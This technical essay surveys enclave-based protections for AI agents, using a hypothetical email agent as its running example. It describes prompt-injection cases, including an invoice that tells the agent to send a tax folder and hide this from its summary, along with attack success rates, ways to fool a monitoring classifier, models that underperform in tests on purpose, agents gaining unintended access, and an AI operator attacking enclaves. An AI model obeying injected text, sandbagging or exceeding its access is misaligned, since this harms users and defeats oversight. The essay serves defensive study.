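Reading the source code is a fairly good way to learn how ordinary software behaves, provided that outsiders can rebuild the measured program from that source. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026) sets the same condition. A reader can follow a password through the code and see where it goes. Reviewers miss bugs, but the source contains the information they need to find them.

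Reading the code that runs a language model doesn't show how an agent will behave, because the code is mostly arithmetic and the model's output depends on billions of weights. The user can check that these are the weights the model provider released, but can't tell by reading them whether the agent will forward a document if a letter contains an instruction to do so. Forough and colleagues point out that a model poisoned during training would also pass attestation.

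They trace the problem to how agents make decisions. In an ordinary online service, fixed code decides what happens and keeps incoming data separate from its instructions. In an agent, the model chooses which tool to call, and anything it has read, including text from strangers, can affect that choice. The limits on what the agent may do are often just sentences in the text the model reads.

### Instructions hidden in the mail

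Suppose a stranger sends the user an invoice and adds instructions at the bottom for the agent to send the tax folder to a new accountant and leave this out of its daily summary. The agent does both. The enclave kept the documents secret until the agent sent them. If the user's laptop then requests a fresh attestation report, every check succeeds, because nobody has altered the program.

This is prompt injection. Forough and colleagues cite the example of EchoLeak, a 2025 flaw that allowed a single email to make Microsoft's Copilot leak sensitive data without the user doing anything.

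This method requires no access to the machine. An operator can therefore use it by emailing the agent, even though the processor blocks the operator from the agent's memory.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. To succeed, an attack usually had to make the agent take a harmful action and leave it out of its final reply. In one scenario, a marketing email made an assistant mark a message about a contract deadline as read and omit it from a summary of urgent mail. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5 percent of attempts for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Even at 0.5 percent, a hundred independent attempts would have about a 39 percent chance of at least one success. Real attackers should succeed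 less often, because the contestants could see the agent's conversation and knew exactly which action to aim for.

Newer models resist human attackers much better, but automated attackers have improved too. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, November 2026) tested seven models on 100 artificial scenarios, with up to 320 automated attempts at each. Gemini 4 Argon resisted in 66 scenarios, while the open-weight models Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash each resisted in one. These figures probably overstate the danger to a deployed agent, because the injected text asked for harmless actions, which a model has less reason to refuse, and the researchers had switched off Gemini's defences outside the model.

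Some attacks do damage without stealing anything. *INFUSE* (2026) found that attackers hijacked Claude Haiku 4.5 in only 8.4 percent of cases, compared with a benchmark average of 19.6 percent. But the share of ordinary tasks it completed fell from 75.0 to 52.6 percent under attack.

Reproducible builds make this problem somewhat worse. A developer who publishes the agent's exact program, instructions and model so that outsiders can verify the measurement also gives attackers an identical copy to practise on. They can test thousands of letters in private and send only one that works. I still think publication is worth this risk, because it helps outsiders find any back door the developer has planted, and a back door would work reliably.

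### Proving that a filter ran

A guardrail is a program that checks an agent's inputs, tool calls or replies and blocks those that break its rules. Users of someone else's agent normally have only the developer's word that it has one. Proof-of-Guardrail, the system by Jin and colleagues, addresses a developer who advertises a guardrail and then skips, weakens or misconfigures it. It also lets an honest developer keep the agent itself private:

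1. The developer starts an enclave with a public wrapper program that contains the guardrail. The hardware measures this program.
2. The developer loads the private agent, which the hardware does not measure.
3. The agent can reach a language model only through a local server in the wrapper, which applies the guardrail to everything that passes.
4. The wrapper obtains an attestation report that commits to the reply, using the formula given earlier, and the user checks it against the published program.

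Jin and colleagues built this for OpenClaw, an open-source agent, and ran it on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves as a Telegram chatbot. The verifier caught every change in the tampering tests described earlier, which used this set-up. Guardrail checks and replies took 25 to 38 percent longer than without an enclave. The machine cost $0.192 an hour, or about $138 a month, which a business could easily afford but a hobbyist might not. A small ordinary machine that can run OpenClaw costs about $7.50 a month. The price is higher mainly because the enclave must hold all its software in memory.

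The guardrail was the weak point. Llama Guard 3, a model that classifies text as safe or unsafe, caught 54 percent of the unsafe content in the test, and 59 percent of what it flagged was unsafe. Its F1 score, which combines these two figures and would be 1 for a perfect filter, was 0.56. A second guardrail, which checked facts by searching the web, missed about a fifth of the false statements.

Jin and colleagues say their system does not prove that an agent is safe. A guardrail makes mistakes even when nobody is trying to fool it, and a malicious developer can study the public code to find a way past it. They give the example of a financial news agent that gives misleading advice while presenting a valid proof. Since few users could judge a guardrail themselves, they recommend that users insist on ones the research community considers best practice.

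In the experiment, both the agent's model, GPT-5.1, and Llama Guard ran on outside services, so the attestation report shows that the wrapper sent the text to be checked but not which model checked it. The design does not try to hide conversations from the developer. In the Telegram version, the report commits only to the reply, not the question, so a developer could presumably present a genuine "yes" as the answer to a different question.

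A content filter is also the wrong kind of check for the email agent, because a polite message with the tax folder attached contains nothing toxic or false. A guardrail would have to detect that the user never asked for it to be sent.

### Tying a model to its test results

Someone who cannot read a model can test it. But auditors want to keep their questions secret, so that developers cannot train a model to pass, and developers want to keep their weights secret. A user also has no way to tell whether the model that passed is the one now answering. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, use enclaves for all three problems. The auditor and the model provider each send their material to an enclave in encrypted form, and the enclave runs the test and publishes a signed result. A second enclave later runs the model for users, after checking that its hash matches the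 one in the audit. The two reports make these connections:

- *audit: (model, test code, test data) → score*
- *use: (model, prompt) → (reply, score)*

The user can keep the second report and show it to a regulator if the reply turns out to be harmful.

The prototype ran a compressed version of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters on Nitro Enclaves, which could not use a GPU. It produced 1.84 tokens per second, so a 200-token reply would take almost two minutes. It cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, against $2.61 on an unprotected processor with the same number of cores and $0.12 on a GPU. Schnabl and colleagues give their overhead as 21.7 times the cost of a GPU, but that figure matches the unprotected processor's cost relative to a GPU. By their prices, the enclave cost about 48 times as much as the GPU. They expect protected GPUs to reduce the overhead to perhaps five times.

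Compression also lowered accuracy. The enclave's compressed model answered 51.4 percent of general-knowledge questions correctly, compared with 58.9 percent for the uncompressed model on a GPU. A score therefore applies only to the exact version of the model tested, which is a good reason to tie it to that version's hash.

An attested test result is only as informative as the test itself. Kurakin and colleagues show that a security score can depend on which model runs the attack. With 150 attempts per scenario, Gemini 4 Argon resisted in nearly every scenario when weaker models attacked it, but in only 87 of 100 when it attacked itself. An enclave could have correctly signed the first result, which would still have misled anyone facing the stronger attacker. Some models also deliberately underperform in tests, a problem that Schnabl and colleagues mention but do not claim to solve. The prototype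 tested a model by itself, while the email agent adds instructions, tools and months of correspondence that no auditor has seen.

### Checking actions against the job

*Attestation is All You Need* (Li, Niu and colleagues, 2026) introduces AEGIS, a system that monitors what an agent does after it starts. It is designed for shared supercomputers, where an agent runs with all its user's permissions. If a hidden instruction takes over the agent, the usual access checks still pass because the agent is authorised.

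Under AEGIS, each job has a signed list that names the files, network addresses and tools it may use and limits how much data it may send. A monitor attached to the operating system's kernel records what the agent does and signs a summary every second. A central verifier compares the summaries with the list and can slow the agent down, suspend it or end the job. It also compares agents' activity, because one agent may leave stolen data in a shared folder for another to send out.

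AEGIS detected each of four kinds of attack in all three trials, typically within half a second. It raised no false alarms on 42 actions across six ordinary workflows. Simpler defences, such as strict sandboxing, detected at most two of the four attacks. These results are promising, but the test was small and the same team wrote both the attacks and the rules.

In the half second before AEGIS detected an attack, between 50 and 519 bytes typically left the machine, which is enough to leak most passwords. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the system contains an attack after its first step but does not prevent it, and that its guarantee is only as strong as the list of permitted actions. That would be a serious problem for the email agent, whose job is to read the folder and send mail. The monitor records connections and amounts of data, not who receives an email, so sending the tax folder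 through the approved mail server might look like normal activity.

The system also does not use an enclave, despite its name. It assumes that the kernel, monitor and scheduler are trustworthy, but the operator of a rented machine controls all three. According to *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026), using enclaves to provide evidence that someone with authority approved an agent's actions remains an open gap, and adapting the hardware to agents is a significant engineering challenge.

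| System | What the evidence connects | What the user must still trust |
|---|---|---|
| Proof-of-Guardrail | A reply and the guardrail program that handled it | Amazon, the outside model services and the guardrail's judgement |
| Attestable audits | A reply, the model behind it and that model's test score | Amazon and the auditor's choice of tests |
| AEGIS | An agent's recorded actions and the rules for its job | The operator and whoever wrote the rules |

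The fifth premise can therefore hold for the ordinary code around a model, if someone competent has read it, but a user can have at best a good test record for the model itself. Assurance is strongest where ordinary code controls whether an action is carried out, because a reader can check that code, and the hardware can measure it.

### Watching for abuse without seeing the data

Enclaves also protect people who use agents to do harm. A fraudster could rent a confidential virtual machine and have an agent write thousands of deceptive letters, and the operator would see only encrypted data. AI companies that run their models in enclaves have the same problem, because they usually detect abuse by examining conversations.

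Gloria Z argues that privacy is compatible with preventing misuse if the safeguards run inside the measured program. Every request would pass through a safety filter, and flagged material would go to another private system for a decision. The user could verify that the program sends conversations nowhere else, and the provider could verify that the filter is present. A provider could enforce use of the filter by releasing the key to its weights only to a program that includes it, but could not stop anyone from running a freely downloadable model without one. Tetali's *Improving Safety with Privacy* makes a similar case for OpenAI and lists appeals, incidents and software updates among the remaining challenges.

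A filter that sees one message at a time will miss a harmful plan spread over many harmless-looking ones. Detecting such a plan requires logs, which some customers refuse to allow. The post *auditor in a box tools for third party auditing* explains why they have reason to: a classifier that searches conversations for biological weapons can search for political opinions as soon as someone changes its instructions, and the customer would not know. The post proposes this arrangement:

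1. The customer and the AI company sign a plan that fixes what the company may ask about the logs and what form the answers take.
2. An enclave creates a key pair and keeps the private key. The company encrypts each conversation with the public key and stores only the encrypted version.
3. When the company submits a question, the enclave checks it against the plan. If it fits, an open-source language model inside the enclave reads the logs and answers.
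4. Only the agreed output leaves the enclave. This can be as little as a single yes or no.

*Enabling Verifiably-Scoped Monitoring through Large Language Models and Trusted Compute* describes the same protocol and adds that any change of scope needs new signatures from both sides. This improves on a written promise. However, the one-bit limit applies to each run, so the plan should also limit the number of runs, since a thousand yes-or-no answers can reveal a lot about one customer.

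The classifier is a language model that takes as input text written by the people it monitors. They can include instructions to the classifier in that text, and because the model is public, they can test those instructions on their own copy first. The post suggests choosing at random among several models and letting each party add its own secret detector. Nobody has yet tested the system against an opponent trying to break it, and the demonstration lets any visitor sign in as both parties.

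False alarms are another problem. Llama Guard wrongly flagged 11 percent of the safe content in Jin and colleagues' test. If a service handled 100,000 messages, 100 of them harmful, a filter with the same error rates would flag 54 harmful messages and about 11,000 harmless ones. Having people read every flagged message would remove much of the promised privacy. The post instead proposes an appeal inside the enclave, where the flagged party can correct the data or propose a second question that would clear them. The post predicts that this will settle almost any dispute because a wrongly accused party has evidence of its innocence. That seems optimistic, because a language model still judges the appeal and, while a company may be able to show that a suspicious phrase is a product name, a private person often cannot prove what they meant.

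Stronger models would make fewer mistakes, but they may not fit inside the enclave. In *Agentic Witnessing* (2026), a language model answers true-or-false questions about private records. It can be either a small model inside the enclave or a frontier model outside it, but the outside model's provider sees some of the records.

Attestation can show that a monitored program is running, but not that nothing else is. Gloria Z notes that an operator can show an auditor one compliant virtual machine and start a second one on the same computer with no filter or log. In her example, the operator of a data centre with 10,000 GPUs hides 1 percent of its capacity. In roughly 100 days, the hidden share could perform 10²⁴ operations, the strict limit in a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. To address this gap, *auditor in a box tools for third party auditing* relies on a human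 auditor with access to the company's systems, who returns regularly to check that the monitoring is still connected to the real service.

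## Protecting tools, memory, credentials and other agents

Reviewers can read and test an agent's whole program without learning what an outside service does with the data the agent sends it. The argument's sixth premise therefore requires the parts of the agent that matter to lie inside the enclave. The email agent has six parts to place:

| Part | In the email agent | Can it go inside an enclave? | What remains exposed |
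|---|---|---|---|
| Model | The language model that reads and drafts letters | Yes, on a protected GPU, if the developer has the weights | Every prompt, if an outside company runs the model |
| Working memory | The current letter, search results and draft | Yes | Leaks through side channels |
| Stored memory | The documents and the user's past corrections | Only the key; the encrypted files sit on the operator's disk | The operator can delete the files or restore old ones |
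| Credentials | The email password | Yes | The mailbox itself, which the mail service holds |
| Tools | A folder search and the mail service | The search, yes; the mail service, only if its owner chooses | Whatever the agent sends to the service |
| Other agents | A bookkeeping agent run by another firm | Yes, if that firm chooses | Whatever the email agent passes on |

Working memory includes a cache of the text the model has already processed. The operator of an unprotected GPU can access this cache. Forough and colleagues cite LeftoverLocals, a flaw that let one customer's program read data that another customer's program had left in shared GPU memory and reconstruct the conversation.

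### What an outside service sees

Suppose the developer rents a model from an outside provider. To answer one letter, the agent sends the provider the letter, the relevant documents, its own instructions and the result of each search. The provider can read all of it, even if the enclave around the agent is perfect. Similarly, if the agent runs a web search that names the user's illness, the search provider can read the query.

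The developer can avoid this by running a downloadable model inside the enclave, or by choosing a provider that runs its own model in one and lets the agent check the attestation report. Otherwise the agent can only limit what it sends. In *Protecting Private Values in Tool-Using LLM Agents via Recoverable Context Projection*, Li, Cai and colleagues (2026) replace private values with placeholders before sending the text to the remote model. If the model issues a call to pay an invoice, trusted local software fills in the real account number and masks it again in the bank's response.

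This works for account numbers, which the model can handle without knowing them, but less well for letters, because a model cannot draft a sensible reply about a diagnosis without knowing what it is. The method also relies on a smaller local model to find private values, and that model may miss some.

Even if the operator cannot read any of the data, it can see which services the agent contacts, when, and how much the agent sends. It may be able to infer what the agent is doing from a burst of traffic to a law firm's server, for example.

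### The cost of keeping the model inside

Running a large model inside the boundary requires protected GPUs. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, measured what this costs on a server with Intel TDX and eight B200s, from the generation after the H100. They ran each model with protection on and off on the same machine:

| Model | GPUs | Configuration | Throughput lost |
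|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M2.7 (229 billion parameters) | 4 | 1,024 tokens in, 2,048 out, 32 requests at once | 1.5% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 8 | The same | 2.8% to 3.6% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 8 | The same, but 256 tokens out | 14.4% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 1 | Modified software; 1,024 tokens in, 256 out | Under 1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 1 | Standard software; 16 to 64 requests at once | 34% to 39% |

The losses have two main causes. With protection on, each command from the processor to the GPU takes about 12 microseconds longer. In a test with another model, the serving software sent about 185 commands for each step of text generation, which added about 2.2 milliseconds to a step that normally took 4.5. Software that bundles the commands avoids most of this delay. The large loss on Qwen3-8B also came from software, which had to wait for each result to return from the GPU before continuing.

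The other cause of the slowdown is the encryption of traffic between GPUs, which better software cannot remove. It mostly slows the phase in which the model reads its input, so the overall percentage slowdown is smaller when answers are long. Training, where the GPUs exchange data constantly, slowed by 10 to 13 percent with 16-bit numbers.

An email agent reads a lot and writes little, so the headline figure of 1.5 percent is too low for it. With answers of 256 tokens, MiniMax-M2.7 on four GPUs lost 9 percent at about 4,000 tokens of input and 14.5 percent at 32,000. Those runs had some optimisations switched off, which probably exaggerates the loss, but a developer can still expect to lose about a tenth. That is a modest loss for keeping every email away from a model provider. Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential AI, which has an interest in reporting low figures, and they did not measure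 how long attestation or start-up takes.

### Omega

Bodea and colleagues designed Omega to protect a whole agent, including its model and tool calls, on a rented machine. The obvious approach is to give each agent its own confidential virtual machine, but these take about 18 seconds to start, and AMD's hardware allows only about 500 per server. Omega therefore puts many agents in one confidential virtual machine and separates them with privilege levels that AMD's processor enforces:

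- At the top, a small monitor records what the machine loads and decides which memory the lower levels may use.
- In the middle, a platform starts the agents, encrypts their stored data, connects to the protected GPU and checks every tool call.
- At the bottom, the agents and the program that runs the model each have their own memory. Agents cannot use the network except through the platform.

Attesting all of this for every request would be slow. In tests it took 8.3 seconds to attest the platform, 15.6 for the model and 1.6 for the agent. Omega measures the parts that stay the same once, and then only what is new:

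1. The user's laptop attests the platform and sets up an encrypted connection with it. The AMD report also commits to the GPU's own report, so the laptop can check both.
2. When the user first runs an agent, the platform measures its code, model and rules, and keeps the hashes in protected memory.
3. For each request, the platform measures only the input, the user's rules and the result, which takes about 0.2 seconds. It combines these with the stored hashes in a new report.

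Bodea and colleagues checked this protocol with Tamarin, a tool similar to ProVerif. They proved that when a user accepts a report, a genuine Omega machine produced the result for that request, and that an attacker on the network learned neither the request nor the result. The proof assumes that the AMD and NVIDIA reports are sound, so it would not hold if an attacker stole an attestation key.

The checks on tool calls address hijacked agents. The platform compares each call with a list of rules that the agent cannot read or change. Rules can name the permitted services and functions, restrict the values the agent passes to them, limit the number of calls or require the user's approval. In simplified form, a rule for the email agent might be:

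*allow send_email if the recipient is on the approved list and the agent has sent fewer than 20 emails*

The team tested such rules against five kinds of attack, including leaking a file by email and buying an item twice. The attacks succeeded 90 to 100 percent of the time without the rules and never with them, though stopping attacks that changed a payment amount depended on the user refusing to confirm the payment. Each check took about 40 milliseconds, compared with 1.67 seconds for the model's own work. The tools were simulated, and the same team wrote both the attacks and the rules, so real attackers may well find gaps.

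Blocking the harmful call did not ensure that the model completed the original task. The best of three models called the right tool for 99 percent of tasks without an attack, 71 percent under attack, and 81 percent under attack with the rules on.

A list of approved recipients would stop the email agent from sending the tax folder to a stranger posing as an accountant. But routine correspondence includes emails from people who are not on the list, and the user cannot approve each reply while the laptop is shut. A compromise might let the agent reply to anyone but attach files only for approved recipients. Even then, the agent could copy a sentence from a document into a reply, and these rules would not prevent that.

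Omega took 7 percent longer per step than ordinary virtual machines and 36 percent longer than containers, a lighter way of separating programs. Compared with one confidential virtual machine per agent, it was 5 to 20 percent faster and started agents 181 times as fast. These figures have a serious limitation because the prototype lacked both the verified start-up and the privilege levels, which are Omega's main internal protection. Bodea and colleagues estimate that switching between levels would add at most 0.03 percent, which is plausible. Their threat model excludes physical attacks and side channels.

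### AgenTEE and the user's own device

*AgenTEE* (Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues, 2026) puts the agent on the user's phone or a similar device. The agent, the model and each outside company's application run in separate confidential virtual machines, using Arm's new Confidential Compute Architecture. Before a company sends any secrets to its virtual machine, it checks that machine's attestation report.

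This arrangement protects different people than Omega's does. The companies want to keep the device's owner and operating system from copying their model weights and instructions. The user has to trust the device, because requests and answers pass through its ordinary operating system.

The designs also differ in how the parts communicate. On AMD's processors, each confidential virtual machine has its own encryption key, so two of them cannot share protected memory. Omega avoids the problem by keeping all its agents in one virtual machine. AgenTEE uses an extension to Arm's design that lets separate virtual machines share memory once each has verified the other.

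No hardware with the Arm design was on sale, so Abdollahi and colleagues used a prototype on a small development board. Protection increased the time to produce a complete answer by less than 5.15 percent. The models ran without a GPU and had at most a billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards. The larger one still took almost five minutes to answer a typical chatbot question, with or without protection. The researchers acknowledge that they cannot use the board to predict exactly how future hardware will perform.

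Running the email agent at home would remove the cloud operator, but the user would have to leave a device switched on and accept a weaker model than a data centre could run. The mail service would still have access to the same emails.

### Old copies of stored memory

AMD's ownership table stops a hypervisor from putting an old page back into an enclave's memory, but it does not cover the disk. The email agent encrypts its saved notes and attaches a code that reveals any alteration. When the agent restarts, the operator can give it last month's notes instead of yesterday's. The old file passes every check because it was once the correct file. A version number inside the file does not help, since the old file has the old number.

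*ElephantAgent* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this on a coding agent whose notes recorded which of two review services could receive confidential code. A newer version of the notes had withdrawn one service's permission. When the researchers restored the older version, the agent sent confidential code to that service in all ten trials. Five existing defences against tampering with agents failed in at least seven trials out of ten. The old notes contain no malicious text for a filter to detect, because the user wrote them.

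Their solution keeps a record of the latest state somewhere the operator cannot rewind:

1. After each request, the enclave hashes the agent's tool descriptions, instructions, conversation history and notes. It sends the hash to a ledger that runs in several Intel TDX enclaves.
2. The ledger numbers its entries and accepts entry *n* + 1 only after entry *n*.
3. Before the next request, the enclave hashes the files on disk and asks the ledger for its latest entry, including a fresh random number in the request.
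4. If the hashes differ, the agent stops.

This blocked every attempt and slowed the agent by 2 to 7 percent, excluding variation in the model's response time. The user must approve any edit made outside the agent, since the system cannot otherwise tell it from tampering. Omega numbers the entries in its stored log with a trusted counter for the same purpose.

ElephantAgent depends on attestation to identify the genuine ledger, so an operator with a stolen Intel key might be able to substitute a false one. The tests used a model on DeepSeek's servers and assumed the connection to it was secure. They show that the agent had the right notes, but DeepSeek could read any notes included in a prompt.

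Restoring an old state can cause harm even when the operator is honest. If a machine fails and the operator restores the latest backup, the agent may have no record of an invoice it has already paid and may try to pay it again. *Always-On Agents* (2026) explains that a language model words its request slightly differently the second time, so the receiving service may treat it as new. The survey found that only 27 of 435 works on such agents offered any way to roll back. *Safe to Resume?* (2026) also lists unrecorded outside effects among the ways a legitimate restore can go wrong.

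ElephantAgent does not fully solve this problem, because its agent calls its tools before it records the new state in the ledger. If the operator crashes the machine in between, the agent may already have sent an email that it has no record of once restored. Developers could reduce this risk by having the agent record each irreversible action before carrying it out and check with the outside service afterwards whether it succeeded.

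### Reports that go stale

An agent may rely on a single attestation report for weeks, while a chatbot can obtain a new one for each question. If AMD announces a firmware flaw during those weeks, the agent still has any password it was already given.

One remedy is to make access expire. The Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure* (2026) describes an early draft specification for companies that run another firm's model on their own servers. The enclave must keep renewing its authorisation, or else stop serving the model and erase its key. The specification's public example uses simulated attestation evidence.

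The email agent could work the same way. A key broker would give it a one-hour pass to the mailbox, and would issue the next one only after checking a new attestation report against the latest firmware requirements. A machine with a newly discovered flaw would lose access within an hour of the broker's update. The mail service should enforce the time limit, because the operator may control the clock on the agent's machine. The check at renewal would not detect that someone had taken over the agent since launch.

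### Credentials the agent can use but not reveal

An enclave hides an agent's email password from the operator but not from the agent itself, and a malicious email may trick the agent into revealing it. Developers often make this easy by storing keys in unencrypted environment variables. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026) notes that many agent frameworks guide them to do so.

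In *CapSeal* (Jin, Guo and Cheung, 2026), a trusted program called a broker holds the password instead of the agent, and the agent asks the broker to carry out specific actions. *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (2026) describes a similar system, which gives the agent's code the names of its connections to outside services but not the keys.

These designs protect against a misled agent, but a hostile operator could still read the password from the memory of an unprotected broker. The email agent's password needs protection from both, so the broker should run inside the enclave but isolated from the agent, as the middle layer of Omega does. A hijacked agent could then no longer reveal the password, but it could still ask the broker to send the tax folder, so the broker also needs rules about which requests to allow.

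Most such credentials work for anyone who has a copy. *Agent Authenticator* (2026) proposes replacing them with a separate key for each service that stays in hardware. The user would sign a statement of what the agent may do and could approve individual actions from another device. The agent would also present evidence about the environment it runs in. A leaked conversation log would then be much less dangerous, but only for services that accept the new keys.

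### Three agents and one unattested link

Suppose the user asks the email agent to prepare a tax return. The agent passes 60 receipts to a bookkeeping agent, which another firm runs in an enclave. The bookkeeping agent cannot read 12 handwritten ones, so it forwards them to a third agent that specialises in handwriting and runs on an ordinary server.

| Link | Attestation checked? | Who can read the data or change the answer |
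|---|---|---|
| Laptop to email agent | Yes | Only the attested program |
| Email agent to bookkeeping agent | Yes | Only the attested program |
| Bookkeeping agent to handwriting agent | No | The operator of the handwriting agent |

The third operator can read the 12 receipts but not the other 48. But if that operator changes one amount, the bookkeeping agent adds it to the rest, making the total, the tax due and the finished return wrong. This can happen even though the user has valid attestation reports from two agents that both did what their code required.

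The user could rely on the whole chain if each agent's measured code rejected any unattested partner. The laptop verifies the email agent's code, which verifies the bookkeeping agent's code, which would have rejected the handwriting agent. In the same way, a laptop can rely on a virtual machine to check the GPU that the virtual machine uses. *Authorization Propagation in Agent2Agent Systems* (2026) describes a prototype with four participants that applies a similar rule to permissions, so that one failed check stops both the task and any further forwarding.

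Such a chain is hard to build between independent firms. Each agent needs its partners' expected measurements, which change with every update. When two agents must verify each other, each program can't simply contain the other's hash, because nobody could compute either hash first. *Bootstrapping Mutual Attestation with Kleene's Second Recursion Theorem* (2026) describes a common way round this, in which all the machines load the same image and a separate setting gives each its role. That suits one company's servers better than three competing firms. The partners may also use different hardware. *AI Identity* (2026) describes CrossGuard, which lets Intel and AMD enclaves attest to each other.

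Signed records can at least show afterwards who was responsible. *Attacks and Defenses in Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems with Hop-by-Hop Task Decomposition* (2026) points out that separate signatures are not enough, because an auditor must also be able to link each task to the one that led to it. Liu and Yu (2026), in *Attesting Outputs and Delegation Ancestry in Multi-Agent AI Systems*, record which company released an output and whether both sides authorised the handover. In their test, this raised the average task time from 770.8 to 813.1 milliseconds, or about 5 percent. In the tax example, these records would link the false amount to the handwriting agent's operator, but only after somebody had noticed the error.

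Permissions can also get lost when one agent hands a task to another. Each agent summarises the task for the next and may call a tool with a credential that identifies the program but not the user. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) calls this the transitive delegation problem. The user may have told the email agent not to share medical receipts. If the bookkeeping agent leaves that instruction out of its summary, the handwriting agent never receives it, and no attestation report records the omission.

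The Model Context Protocol (MCP) connects agents to tools, and the Agent2Agent protocol connects them to one another. Neither specification included attestation when Forough and colleagues surveyed the field in May 2026. They cite an analysis of MCP that found that a tool server could claim any permission, and that prompt injection succeeded 23 to 41 percent more often than in comparable systems without the protocol. An extension called AttestMCP adds proof of a server's permissions and of who sent each message.

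### Whether the pieces fit together

Forough and colleagues concluded that no broadly established framework yet combines these protections in one system for agents. They compared seven designs against nine security goals. Omega did best, with direct protection for five goals and partial protection for memory, for the origin and freshness of data, and against side channels. None of the seven fully protected freshness or fully resisted side channels. Most of the evidence concerned single calls to a model, so it is of little use for judging how well the designs protect an agent's memory or its interactions with other agents.

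Later work has filled several gaps. ElephantAgent gives stored memory the freshness that the survey found missing, Liu and Yu trace outputs across companies, and the Blackwell benchmark answers some of the survey's questions about the speed of large models. The conclusion still holds, because each work solves one part of the problem and depends on the other parts being sound. ElephantAgent relies on the link to an outside model. Liu and Yu rely on each company's own software to sign honestly, and ran their test on a single Apple computer. No one has yet published a test of Omega with its privilege levels switched on. IBM Research similarly wrote in the abstract of a 2026 talk that smooth use of enclaves for fast-changing agents has "been elusive".

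A developer could still protect much of the email agent now by running a downloadable model on a protected GPU, keeping the password in a separate broker, and checking stored memory against a ledger. The sixth premise would then hold for everything except the mail service and the people the agent writes to. They have to read the emails, so the user has to trust them even with an enclave.

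## When the untrusted party is an AI system

The operator of the email agent's machine may be an AI system. A hosting company could put one in charge of its servers, or an agent could end up with administrator rights that nobody meant it to have. OpenAI reported that in July 2026 some of its agents had gained unintended access to the company's research computers.

An enclave protects the user fairly well against an AI system that operates the server, because some of the most damaging attacks need someone to physically open the machine. It helps less when the AI system runs inside the enclave, where the operator cannot inspect it, or when the operator is an AI developer and outsiders want to know what its whole data centre is running.

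### An AI system with administrator rights

The hosting company's AI system might try to obtain the user's email password, perhaps because an intruder told it to. On an ordinary virtual machine, it could search the memory for the password, as a human administrator could. To get the password out of an enclave, it would need an attack like those in the earlier sections, and only some of these work without a person at the server.

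| Kind of attack | Examples | Does it need a person on site? |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping the agent, or delaying and discarding its messages | – | No |
| Using a processor or firmware flaw that host software can reach | StackWarp, Fabricked, BreakFAST, Staleus | No |
| The same, with a plug-in device | Mior | Probably not, since servers for AI work usually contain a graphics card |
| Rewriting the motherboard's firmware chip | Root seed extraction on Milan | No, if the server allows remote management |
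| Watching side channels from the host | TDXRay, PowerHooK | No |
| Tapping or disturbing the memory wires | Battering RAM, WireTap, TEE.fail, DDRop | Yes, to install the device |
| Using an attestation key stolen from another machine | A possible result of WireTap or TEE.fail | Only to steal the key |

AMD describes the Fabricked attacker as having administrative privileges on the machine, which an AI system that manages servers may well have. PowerHooK needs no probe because it uses power readings that the hypervisor can obtain through software. AMD points out that SEV-SNP has an option to block this access. A company that lets an AI system manage its servers could reduce the danger by withholding control of the hypervisor and the BIOS, which most of these attacks require.

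Physical attacks are harder for an AI system because it needs an accomplice to install the equipment. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* describes another attack that requires physical access and might let the attacker run code on the security processor. AMD released fixes for it in December 2025 even though it falls outside the company's threat model. An AI system might hire or deceive a technician, but that person would have to get past the guards and could report the request. The second premise of the argument for enclaves is therefore more likely to hold against an AI system than against the company that owns the building.

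This advantage disappears if nobody knows who owns the building. *Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel TDX and Encrypted CVMs* (Patidar, Bindra and colleagues, 2026) describes Targon, a cloud platform on which anonymous owners rent out their machines. Targon sends each owner an encrypted disk and releases the key only after Intel's verification service approves the machine's attestation report. It ties the virtual machine to the owner's IP address and checks the machine again about every 72 minutes, using a fresh random number. Each new Intel report also contains the GPU's report.

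These checks should shut out an AI system that alters the start-up software, and they make it harder to move the encrypted disk to another server. They offer much less protection against an owner with an interposer, who could forge reports from the correct address. Employees of Intel and of Manifold Labs, which runs the platform, wrote the paper, so both companies have an interest in the design.

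### AI systems that find new flaws

A user whose laptop trusts only enclaves running on the latest firmware is safe from most known software attacks. An AI system that could find new attacks would be more dangerous. Researchers have already used AI to find flaws in the code that enclaves depend on.

*Security Assessment of Intel TDX with Support for Live Migration* (Swidowski, Moghimi and colleagues, 2026) reports five vulnerabilities from Google's review of version 1.5 of Intel's TDX module. The worst would have given the hypervisor complete access to a virtual machine, but only if the machine's settings allowed the operator to move it to another server. The other four leaked the module's own memory.

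The team had Google's Gemini models search 97 of the module's functions for one class of leak. This took about five hours and produced about 200 reports, which people spent three days sorting. Sixteen remained, of which Intel had already fixed nine, two would matter only on different hardware, and five were new. The five new ones were assigned three CVE numbers, which appear to account for three of the review's five vulnerabilities, though not the worst one. Intel's *Safeguarding Foundational Technologies* reports another 35 weaknesses, bugs and possible improvements from the whole review.

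That work used Gemini 2.5 Pro, a 2025 model that could not process the module's entire code at once and sometimes overlooked the safety check just before a supposed bug. Newer models need less help. In *Mjolnir* (MacDonald, Lundin and colleagues, 2026), teams of AI agents examined roots of trust, the components that hold a computer's keys and check what it loads. A flaw in one can let an attacker forge attestation evidence. The agents examined about 72,000 lines of firmware and circuit designs from three open projects, Caliptra, OpenTitan and OpenPRoT.

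The projects' maintainers confirmed 64 findings as previously unknown security bugs. Some of these are duplicates, because 37 came from repeated scans of the same firmware. The other 27 came from single scans of five other targets, and five of those 27 were in the circuit design of an OpenTitan chip. Each scan cost between about $8 and $180.

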